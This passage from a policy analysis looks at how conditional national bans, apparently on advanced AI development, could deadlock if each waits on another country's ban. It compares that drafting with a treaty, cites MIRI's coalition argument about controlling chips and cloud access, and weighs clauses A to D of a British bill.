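If other countries copied the condition, it could keep the bans from ever starting. Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. If Britain and the United States each passed an Act that could start only once the other's ban was in force, neither ban could start. Careful drafting can prevent this, for example by treating a foreign ban as in force if it is waiting only for the British one. A treaty prevents it more simply, because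 it can take effect for all its members on the same day.

Deciding how many countries to name is also difficult. MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, acknowledges the fear that countries that halt will fall behind those that do not, but argues that a halt can work without every country if the coalition controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If that is right, a British condition should name only the countries that such a coalition needs, because each extra country named would gain the power to keep the British ban out of force.

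The case against clauses A and B is much stronger than the case for them, because they leave a Home Secretary who opposes the ban almost as free as if Parliament had passed nothing. Clauses C and D are more defensible if an unconditional ban lacks the votes to pass and if the duties to negotiate and report start at once. Even then, the government that passed clause D would be wise to ratify the treaty before leaving office.
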